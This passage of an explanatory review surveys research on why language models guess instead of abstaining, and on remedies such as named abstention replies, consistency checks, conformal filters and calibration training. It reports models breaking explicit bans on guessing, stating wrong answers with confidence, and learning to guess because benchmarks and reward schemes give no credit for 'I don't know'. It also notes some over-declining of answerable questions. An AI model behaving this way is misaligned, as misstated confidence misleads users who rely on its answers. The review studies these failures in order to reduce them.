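| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | 33 | 66 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 54 | 58 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40 | 22 | 35 |

Claude Opus 4 was very good at giving wrong answers on request, even though this goes against its training, but it usually failed to reject a faulty question. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. So a model that can override one habit may still fail to override another.

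Of the two Qwen models, the reasoning version did better overall but much worse on questions with no correct option, and the Chinese scores show the same reversal. This resembles the AbstentionBench finding that reasoning models often gave answers to problems that had none. Reasoning seems to have helped Qwen follow strange instructions but made it less likely to question the task.

The faulty questions came without an instruction to reject them, so these scores don't measure how well models obey a ban on guessing. *Inverse IFEval* bases its explanation of where the habits came from on the researchers' experience of preparing training examples. It didn't test that explanation by changing the examples and retraining a model. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

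A ban on guessing is not obviously an unusual instruction. Camassa and Shiller found that models kept following instructions for longer when the instructions agreed with their training. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat statements such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time on average, compared with 6% for instructions to repeat the opposite statements. A ban on guessing agrees with the honesty that developers say they want, but it may conflict with a habit of answering every question. A model could therefore endorse the ban when asked about it and still break it when answering other questions.

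### Reporting zero after declining

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, published in September 2026, includes a test of instruction following that requires no knowledge of the subject. Fourteen models answered 3,000 questions about invented things, events after their training, obscure facts, and documents with a value removed. In response to a second prompt, they then had to report their confidence from 0 to 100, and were supposed to report 0 if they hadn't given a substantive answer.

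The model received this rule after it had already declined to answer, with its refusal visible in the conversation. The required number was 0 whatever the question, so following the rule took no knowledge of the subject. Yet compliance ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%, and half of the models broke the rule at least 64% of the time.

Some models that broke the rule may have misread it rather than ignored it. On the study's rescaled range of 0 to 1, eleven models mostly reported 1 when they broke the rule, perhaps to flag that they had declined. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95 or 0.98, which could express confidence that declining was right. Someone who has just said "I don't know" and is then asked how sure they are might well reply "completely". Models that did the same followed the ordinary meaning of the question instead of the definition in the prompt.

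Even a 0 is ambiguous, because a model might report it only because its estimated chance of being right is zero. The study also rejected any response for which the service running the model reported that it had used reasoning, and models that reason first might comply more often. The program that sorted the replies by fixed rules was poor at recognising hedged answers, so some replies counted as abstentions may have included a tentative answer, for which 0 was not the required number.

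The same models did well on a task that seems to require more judgment. When a document had the requested value removed, they declined or hedged in 96.6% of 3,624 cases. When the researchers restored the value, the models answered correctly in 99.2%. A visible "[REDACTED]" mark made the gap easy to notice, so the test doesn't tell us how they would handle a document that just didn't mention the value. Still, the results show that models can recognise missing information and then fail to follow a simple rule about how to report it.

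### When wording alone produces abstention

A prompt's wording can make a model decline to answer as well as guess. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions. Each question gave some statements and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and the answer always followed from the statements.

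When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the harder of the two sets of questions, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 69% of the time. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often. One model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty."

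Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on. The models answered about 66% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the models could answer but had abstained because of the prompt.

The 66% is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers to true-or-false questions would be right half the time. Suppose the models knew a share k of the answers and chose at random on the rest. Then

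k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66,

which gives k = 0.32. On that assumption, the models knew about a third of the answers and abstained appropriately on the other two-thirds. Their written reasoning gives a similar picture. An automatic check found that it reached the correct answer in 40.6% of these cases and the wrong one in 37.4%. If a user had asked for answers only above 75% certainty, the models would have been right to decline many of these questions.

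The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on separate questions where it was the correct answer, so they weren't choosing it blindly. The effect was small on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models chose "Unknown" between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time. Among Gemma 4 models trained to follow instructions, the effect was weaker in the larger ones. An extra option therefore helps a model abstain mainly when it is already having difficulty.

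This makes it harder to measure obedience by counting abstentions. A prompt that offers a way to decline may reduce guessing without making the model better at recognising a guess, as Moon found when the prompt listed "I abstain" as a possible reply. A model that breaks a bare "do not guess" might also have declined if the prompt had given it another reply to use. Researchers who compare a ban with no ban should therefore offer the same ways to decline in both conditions.

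### Wrong claims the model doesn't doubt

Problems with the instruction can explain why the same model guesses more under one wording than another, but they can't explain false claims that the model doesn't register as uncertain. If a model treats the 1931 date as well established, it can follow "do not guess" and still state the date. Clearer wording, a shorter conversation or permission to leave a cell blank won't help, because nothing signals to the model that the instruction applies.

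Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers to 100 questions and has some sign of doubt about 28 of those answers. If it obeyed a ban on guessing perfectly, it would withhold those 28 and still give the other 12. Simhi and colleagues found errors like those 12 in all seven models they tested. A stricter ban could remove some of the 12 by making the model decline more questions of every kind, but it would then also decline some it would have answered correctly.

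The wording and position of a ban can't fully explain whether a model follows it. In the clearest example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite declined to answer most of the faulty questions in the video experiment but hardly any of the questions about videos that stopped too early, even though the ban's wording and position were the same in both cases.

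## Why do models guess by default?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Nobody had told the chatbots not to guess, so these answers show the default behavior that an instruction not to guess has to change.

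Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation for the default in a 2025 preprint, a revised version of which was published in *Nature* in April 2026. Next-word training produces a model that makes up facts it hasn't learned. The tests developers use afterwards reward guessing, so later training doesn't fully remove the habit.

### Facts that next-word training can't teach

A model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to sorting photos of pets, where an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs but none can learn to identify a pet's birthday.

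To prove the point, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random, plausible errors. A language model can take this test if any statement it gives a probability above 1/E counts as a "true" verdict, where E is the number of possible errors. They show that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training text.

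The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with the model's writing. A false statement above the cut-off makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/E, so it is at least twice as common in the writing. True statements below the cut-off also matter. If δ is small, the model writes statements from below the cut-off about as often as they appear in the training text. Only a little of that writing can be true, because few statements are true and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E.

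Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date and gets half of the test wrong. Here δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate would be 99.7%.

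For facts without a pattern, this implies that a base model (one trained only to predict the next word) should hallucinate at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. Those may be the ones it gets wrong, since it could have memorised every birthday that appeared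 once.

The full version of the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once and N is the number of examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s = 0.2, 100 million examples and δ close to zero, the bound is about 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, so the round figure of 20% applies to very large collections of text.

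The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask questions in the same proportions as the text covers them. Errors in the text or several possible wordings would only make hallucination more likely. Different proportions could make it more or less likely, because users who ask mostly about celebrities will get fewer invented birthdays than users who ask about their neighbours.

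Finally, δ must be small, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration is about how often the model writes certain statements compared with the training text, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Next-word training tends to keep δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

A model that says "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know a birthday will say so far more often than its training text does, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text isn't enough to prevent hallucinations,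 because a biographer who writes that a date is unknown is describing the historical record, which tells a model little about the gaps in its own knowledge.

Facts that appear only once in training text don't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear there many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poorly suited to storing such details. DeepSeek-V3 is a clearer example of a model unsuited to its task. It miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, a word it processes in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter in its reasoning, counts them correctly.

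### Why a 10% guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 10% chance of being right. If the test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the expected scores are

guessing: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

saying "I don't know": 0.

Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, while a model that always declines scores zero and makes none. Guessing never scores worse than declining, even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Search tools help a model find more answers, but when a search fails, the test still rewards a guess.

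Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, which they took from leaderboards that were popular in mid-2025.

| Benchmark | How it grades a reply | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Match with the correct answer | None |
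| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with the correct answer | None |
| SWE-bench | The software fix passes its tests | None |
| IFEval | A program checks each instruction | None |
| WildBench | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include an admission of ignorance. SWE-bench similarly favours making assumptions, since a coding agent that stops because the bug report omits a detail scores no better than one that submits a broken fix.

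Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues mention exceptions, such as a test of social bias on another leaderboard where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. IFEval is also weak evidence, since there is little reason to decline a request for a 300-word summary without commas.

Accuracy scores can hide guessing. On the SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% right answers and 76.8% wrong ones, while its GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% and 20.8% and declined the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, though it made nearly four times as many errors. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

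Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores when they choose training data, model designs and training methods. That is plausible, but the survey shows only what the tests reward. To show that this kind of grading makes models guess, a researcher would have to train a model with it and see whether the model declines less often.

### What happens when training uses the same grading

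Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a similar experiment in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point. A wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, as in most of the benchmarks.

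All four models then declined fewer unanswerable questions. On one set of word problems with no solution, the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers also removed a key condition from a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard, and a model with this training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the two kinds of training.

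| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined (standard / 10% unanswerable) | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Ordinary maths problems solved (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 70% / 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 72% / 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 43% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 70% / 70% |

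The same training method therefore reduced abstention or greatly increased it, depending on whether abstention could ever earn a reward. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but it declined to answer about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. Larger shares could reduce accuracy on answerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45% when half the problems were unanswerable.

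The factual results don't clearly show that models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, which is how Shi and colleagues interpret them. Every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to decline everything outside mathematics would also have scored close to 100%. The researchers also counted a reply as declining only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know", so they would have missed replies that pointed out the missing number in other words.

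Kirichenko and colleagues likewise saw abstention fall after training that rewarded verifiable answers. But a model trained to reason can still decline questions. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model like o4-mini, declined most of the SimpleQA questions.

The evidence on preference training is mixed. It made Moon's small models more overconfident but improved their scores under the 75% rule. OpenAI's 2023 charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on human or AI feedback reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Such misconceptions and theories may be easier to train away than invented dates, because a person comparing two replies can recognise a well-known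 myth but probably can't tell which of two birthdays is wrong.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic don't ask their models to guess by default. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, it says that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. The December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

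Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's ranking vague, and it does omit the most important detail, which is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and no answer scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −0.1, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.01, so the model should make it. If a wrong answer scores −9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Both scoring rules are consistent with OpenAI's ranking.

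In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence. This requirement is different, because a calibrated model can still offer an answer with a 10% chance of being right, as long as it describes the answer as unlikely to be right. The three confident expansions of PGGB failed both standards.

Neither company's standard has much effect on training unless the rewards reflect it. A company can ask for honest uncertainty in a published document and still choose between two versions of a model by their accuracy on GPQA. OpenAI's advice to developers can also conflict with its preference that models ask. For example, its GPT-5 guide offered a prompt telling coding agents to proceed on the most reasonable assumption.

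### What a default leaves unexplained

The two-part argument explains the PGGB answers well, but it doesn't explain as well why DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays when asked to answer only if it knew. A habit of guessing on tests doesn't by itself explain why a model guesses when told not to, since a student who guesses on every exam can still say "I don't know" when a friend asks for directions.

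Kalai and colleagues argue that models are always in "test-taking" mode. This can explain why a model guesses after being told not to only if the habit it learned on tests carries over to prompts with different instructions. That could happen because training included few prompts where the model was rewarded for obeying an instruction not to guess. The model would then have learned to answer questions without learning that "don't guess" changes what counts as a good reply.

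Training could also teach a model to ignore a ban on guessing. Shi and colleagues added "If you don't know the answer, reply with \boxed{I don't know.}" to every question when they prepared their data, and their blackboard example shows an instruction in the prompt for both kinds of training. If the standard training used the same prompts, the models were repeatedly told they could decline but never got a point for it, so they would have learned that the sentence made no difference to the reward. Shi and colleagues didn't report a comparison with training that left the sentence out, which would show how much of the damage came from the mismatch between the instruction and the reward.

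Rewards for guessing could also make a model overconfident, so that it breaks a ban on guessing unintentionally because it thinks it knows the answer. But the incentive argument doesn't require overconfidence. A model can accurately estimate that its answer has a 10% chance of being right and still guess, because guessing earns more reward on average than not answering.

Differences between models show that the default isn't inevitable. Judging from the SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues report, Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% of the questions when given no instruction about guessing, Grok 4 about 4%, GPT-5 about 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. Their developers faced much the same leaderboards. The newer models tested on AA-Omniscience also differ widely, though its prompt tells them to admit ignorance.

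Claude's caution lowered its accuracy. By default, it answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-5. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, Claude rose to 46% and GPT-5 to 50%, so most of the gap came from Claude declining to answer. Only about a quarter of the answers Claude had withheld were right, compared with more than half of those it gave by default.

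## What makes models guess less?

Developers can try to reduce guessing by changing the prompt, using software to check answers before anyone sees them, changing the model's training, or changing which tools an agent may use. Each method addresses a different part of the problem, and most also reduce the number of correct answers.

| Where the remedy acts | Example | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
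| Prompt | Name the reply to give when a value is missing | The model has no acceptable way to abstain, or doesn't look for support |
| Software that checks answers | Ask twice and withhold the answer if the replies disagree | The model shows signs of doubt but answers anyway |
| Training | Reward accurate statements of confidence | The model misjudges its chance of being right |
| Tools and permissions | Require a person to approve deletions | Nothing in the model, but a wrong guess does less damage |

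### A more precise instruction than "never guess"

Suppose an employer wants a model to extract the start date, salary and notice period from each of 200 employment contracts. The instruction "Never guess" doesn't specify what the model should write in a field it can't fill. A better instruction is "For each field, give the value and the clause where you found it, or write MISSING."

One contract, for a technician, gives the start date in clause 2 and the salary in clause 5. Clause 8 sets a notice period of three months, but only for managers. The correct output is:

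| Field | Value | Where found |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 3 March 2025 | Clause 2 |
| Salary | £31,000 | Clause 5 |
| Notice period | MISSING | |

"For each field" makes the model decide about every value separately, so it can't overlook one doubtful value among several sound ones. Asking for the clause helps the model notice when a value lacks support. Judging whether a clause supports a value is also easier than estimating how likely the value is to be right. "Write MISSING" gives the model a way to abstain.

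No wording can guarantee the last requirement, that the model acts on what it has detected. The model could still write "one month, clause 9", but a person or program can now look up clause 9 and find that it's about holidays.

If the model answers "three months, clause 8", a checker that only looks for the number in the clause will find it. The checker also has to detect that the clause applies only to managers. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) designed a checker of this kind for scientific claims. It splits a claim into its smallest conditions, tests each one against the evidence, and then supports the claim, refutes it or abstains.

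There is evidence for parts of the instruction, but not for the whole. Naming the reply a model should give when it doesn't know had the largest effect on abstention of any wording Moon tried, but it doesn't work on every model. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed the reply "NA" for unknown species. The models classified the invented species anyway in 33.6% of replies, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Because all the names were invented, a model that always replied "NA" would have got a perfect score, so the test doesn't show how many real species a model would decline to classify under the same prompt.

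### Announced rewards and principles

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many correct answers a prompt suppressed by leading models to abstain. The experiment used PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess to see whether it would have been right.

The I-CALM prompt adds three things to a question: a request for the model to state its confidence, a scoring rule (1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and a list of five principles, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The points appear only in the prompt and don't change the model itself.

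The table shows how many right and wrong answers each method gave per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. For the confidence cut-off, the researchers ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and released only the highest-ranked ones, keeping the same number of answers as I-CALM had given.

| Model | Question alone (right / wrong) | Permission to say "I don't know" | Confidence cut-off | I-CALM |
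|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 / 52 | 23 / 6 | 38 / 18 | 36 / 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 / 44 | 48 / 23 | 47 / 23 | 48 / 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 / 66 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 26 | 22 / 23 |

Telling GPT-5 mini that it could admit ignorance removed most of its wrong answers, but also half of its right ones. I-CALM removed 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones per 100 questions. I-CALM was most useful for Llama 3 8B, an old, small model that declined almost everything when given permission to. For Gemini, the two prompts gave users practically the same result.

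Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved abstention by 28.7% over the confidence cut-off, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The 28.7% averages a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, so a developer can infer little from it about how a newer model will behave.

Removing parts of the prompt changed how often GPT-5 mini answered. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, which suggests that stating its confidence as a number kept it from declining indiscriminately. It answered 68% without the principles and 76% without the points, and in both cases a larger share of its answers were wrong.

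The points made GPT-5 mini more cautious, but it didn't calculate with them. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

which means when p is above 0.7. GPT-5 mini was right on only about 65% of the questions it answered. In a version without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100, and the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. They also tried a reward of 40 points for abstaining, which makes answering pointless because a correct answer earns only 1. GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it was able to get right. A developer can therefore use announced points to reduce guessing, but not to set a particular level of certainty.

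### Asking the same question twice

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, software can look for signs of doubt in its answers. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tried one such check on the four frontier models they also tested with a stated threshold. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software gave the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know".

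The numbers below are again per 100 questions. The article gives the share of right answers and a score that subtracts the wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers is the first figure minus the second.

| Model | Right answers (without / with the check) | Wrong answers (without / with the check) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 28 / 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 44 / 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 47 / 15 |
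| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 30 / 20 |

The check removed about four wrong answers for every right one it lost with GPT-5, and about two with Gemini 3 Pro. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok got through the check, compared with two-thirds of Claude's. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions before the check, probably the ones on which its answers would have varied most. Its remaining errors were more often ones it made twice. Asking again can't catch those, just as it couldn't catch DeepSeek-V3's consistent miscounting of letters.

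The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so developers who care about ordinary leaderboards have a reason to leave it out. But when the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Even at a threshold of 0, where the prompt forbade abstaining, scores rose slightly because the model could choose the better of its two answers.

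### A threshold that software applies

Small models rarely followed the threshold in Moon's prompts, so Moon also tried applying it with software outside the model. The software tells the model to answer and never abstain. In a new chat, it shows the model this answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of "yes". It corrects that probability using questions with known answers. For example, if only 60% of the model's answers were right when it gave "yes" a probability of 90%, the software changes 90% to 60%. It releases the answer only if the corrected probability is above the threshold.

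With this method, raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers, a consistency the models lacked. On average, the 12 small models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Those answers were right 71%, 82% and 89% of the time, respectively.

The software withheld many correct answers because these models couldn't judge their own answers very well. When prompted never to abstain, the models got about 47 of every 100 questions right. The software released about 33 of those 47 at a threshold of 0.5 and only about 14 at 0.75.

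The software needs this correction, and the correction depends on the questions used to make it. Without it, the software scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by withholding every answer. It also scored worse than withholding everything when Moon corrected the probabilities on TriviaQA and then tested the software on PopQA, where it released answers to 29% of the questions. When Moon made the correction on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the software was too cautious, but it still beat the "I abstain" wording at a threshold of 0.5. A company that calibrates such a filter on easy customer questions could therefore release guesses on difficult ones.

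The correction doesn't need many labelled questions, however. With OLMo 3, the filter scored below zero at 0.75 when Moon used 100 questions for the correction, but above zero with 200. Using all 2,540 added little more.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's assessment of its own answer with a trained judge. They collected 8,000 answers from Qwen3-14B to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a separate version of the model to predict whether an answer was right from the question and answer alone. At test time, the original model answered, and the judge's prediction determined whether to release the answer.

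They compared this judge with a filter much like Moon's, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Per 100 new TriviaQA questions, the filter released about 16 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while the trained judge released about 26 right and 4 wrong. The judge therefore recovered some of the correct answers that the filter had withheld.

But the judge was trained only on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it did better than the filter but worse than a system that never answered. The grading may exaggerate the errors somewhat, because it marked answers wrong unless they exactly matched a listed answer. A partial check by human reviewers supported the TriviaQA result.

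### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a filter with a mathematical guarantee. The filter adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit how often a system is wrong on new ones.

The developer collects questions with known answers and gives each of the model's replies an uncertainty score. One simple score is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote. The developer decides what share of questions the model should answer and sets a cut-off so that about that share of the replies score below it. The model then answers a new question only if its reply scores below the cut-off.

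If the new question comes from the same source as the n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that the model answers it is therefore between 1 − α and about 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee about correctness follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose c of the n replies were right, and let 1 − β be the share of right replies that the cut-off keeps, adjusted slightly for the size of the sample. Then

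chance that a released answer is right ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

For example, suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 calibration questions right. The developer wants it to answer half of all questions, and the cut-off keeps 400 of the 500 right replies. The bound is about 0.8/0.501 × 0.5, so about 80% of the released answers should be right. The other 100 right replies are above the cut-off and are withheld.

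The result is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that any one answer is right. It also depends on how well the uncertainty score separates right replies from wrong ones. If both had the same scores, the cut-off would keep half of each, and the bound would be about 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore developed a better score from the model's internal activations, based partly on how much the layers that are thought to store facts change the representation of the question. With this score, an average of 75.0% of released answers were right across six datasets. However, developers can't compute the score for a closed model that they use over the internet.

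The formula treats c/n as the exact chance that a new reply is right, but c/n can easily be too high when the sample is small. It also assumes that old and new questions come from the same source, which is a more serious problem. Moon's filter failed when that assumption was false, and a conformal guarantee also stops holding once users ask a different kind of question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

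Training can improve the model's own estimate, which filters leave unchanged. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such training methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

The first attempt used the scoring rule from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Each training prompt stated a randomly chosen confidence threshold, and the rule determined the reward. The model guessed less overall, but the method failed because the threshold hardly affected how often the model declined to answer. It declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty.

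They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model write its confidence, p, next to its answer. They rewarded each reply as follows.

1. At any threshold t, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Answering pays exactly when the chance of being right is above t.
2. The software considers every threshold from 0 to 1. It treats the reply as an answer at thresholds below p and as an abstention at thresholds above p.
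3. It averages the points over all the thresholds. A right answer earns 2p − p², and a wrong one earns −p².

If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = q² − (p − q)².

The second term is a penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when p equals q. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.09 on average by reporting 30% and loses 0.27 on average by reporting 90%. The first term grows with q, so the model also gains by getting more answers right and can't do well just by reporting zero confidence every time.

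The researchers trained the model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 before training and 0.79 after ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers. With no threshold applied, it solved 40% of the problems, slightly more than the 36% after ordinary training, so better confidence did not come with fewer correct answers. A developer can apply whatever threshold a user wants to the confidence number the model writes.

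Some of the improvement carried over to factual questions, which were not part of the training. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The researchers' conclusion that calibration is a skill a model can learn separately from facts seems too generous for this test. With a cut-off of 50%, the model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54% of the questions, up from 14%. But it knew only 6% of the answers, so declining every question would have been the right decision 94% of the time. Instead, it gave wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

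Finally, the researchers tried taking the confidence from the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict whether the model's answer will be right. On the competition problems, the critic's calibration error was 6 points, compared with 18 for the confidence the model wrote. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, both were badly overconfident, and the critic's error was larger, at 67 points compared with 46.

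The researchers also trained versions that give a confidence level for each step of a solution. Software can then highlight doubtful steps and leave the rest of the answer in place. If the model guesses despite being told not to, the highlighting can warn the user, who still keeps the steps that the model had good grounds for.

### Training a model to follow the number

Moon took a more direct approach and trained OLMo 3 on examples that obeyed a threshold stated in the prompt. The threshold was 0.5 or 0.9, and the model learned to answer only when its corrected probability was above it.

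The trained model answered 31% of new questions at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. At 0.75, a threshold absent from its training, it answered 1% and scored no better than if it had always abstained. At 0.3, where it should have answered the most, it answered 17%. It seems to have learned how to respond to two particular instructions without learning to compare its confidence with a number.

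The model's learned behavior was also sensitive to wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions it answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to more than 93%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have thought the model extremely cautious.

Training with four thresholds helped. The model then answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and almost never reversed a decision. At 0.75, it still did no better than it would have by always abstaining, and the request for brevity again made it answer 93% of the time.

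The original method with two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unfamiliar threshold of 0.75, the model's score rose from −0.05 to +0.09. This result comes from a single training run and 500 questions, so it shows that the method doesn't fail on every model, but it doesn't show which models the method will work for.

Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence didn't work either. In two of three runs, it learned to write 29% for almost every answer. Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary the number, and it got a positive score when software applied a threshold to that number. So a reward or set of examples that works on one model may not work on another.

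Terven and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B itself to follow thresholds. They compared four training versions and found no consistent gains, whereas the separate judge clearly helped on familiar questions. Each run used only 504 questions on one machine, so a lab with far more computing power might get a different result. For developers without those resources, a separate judge currently looks like the better choice.

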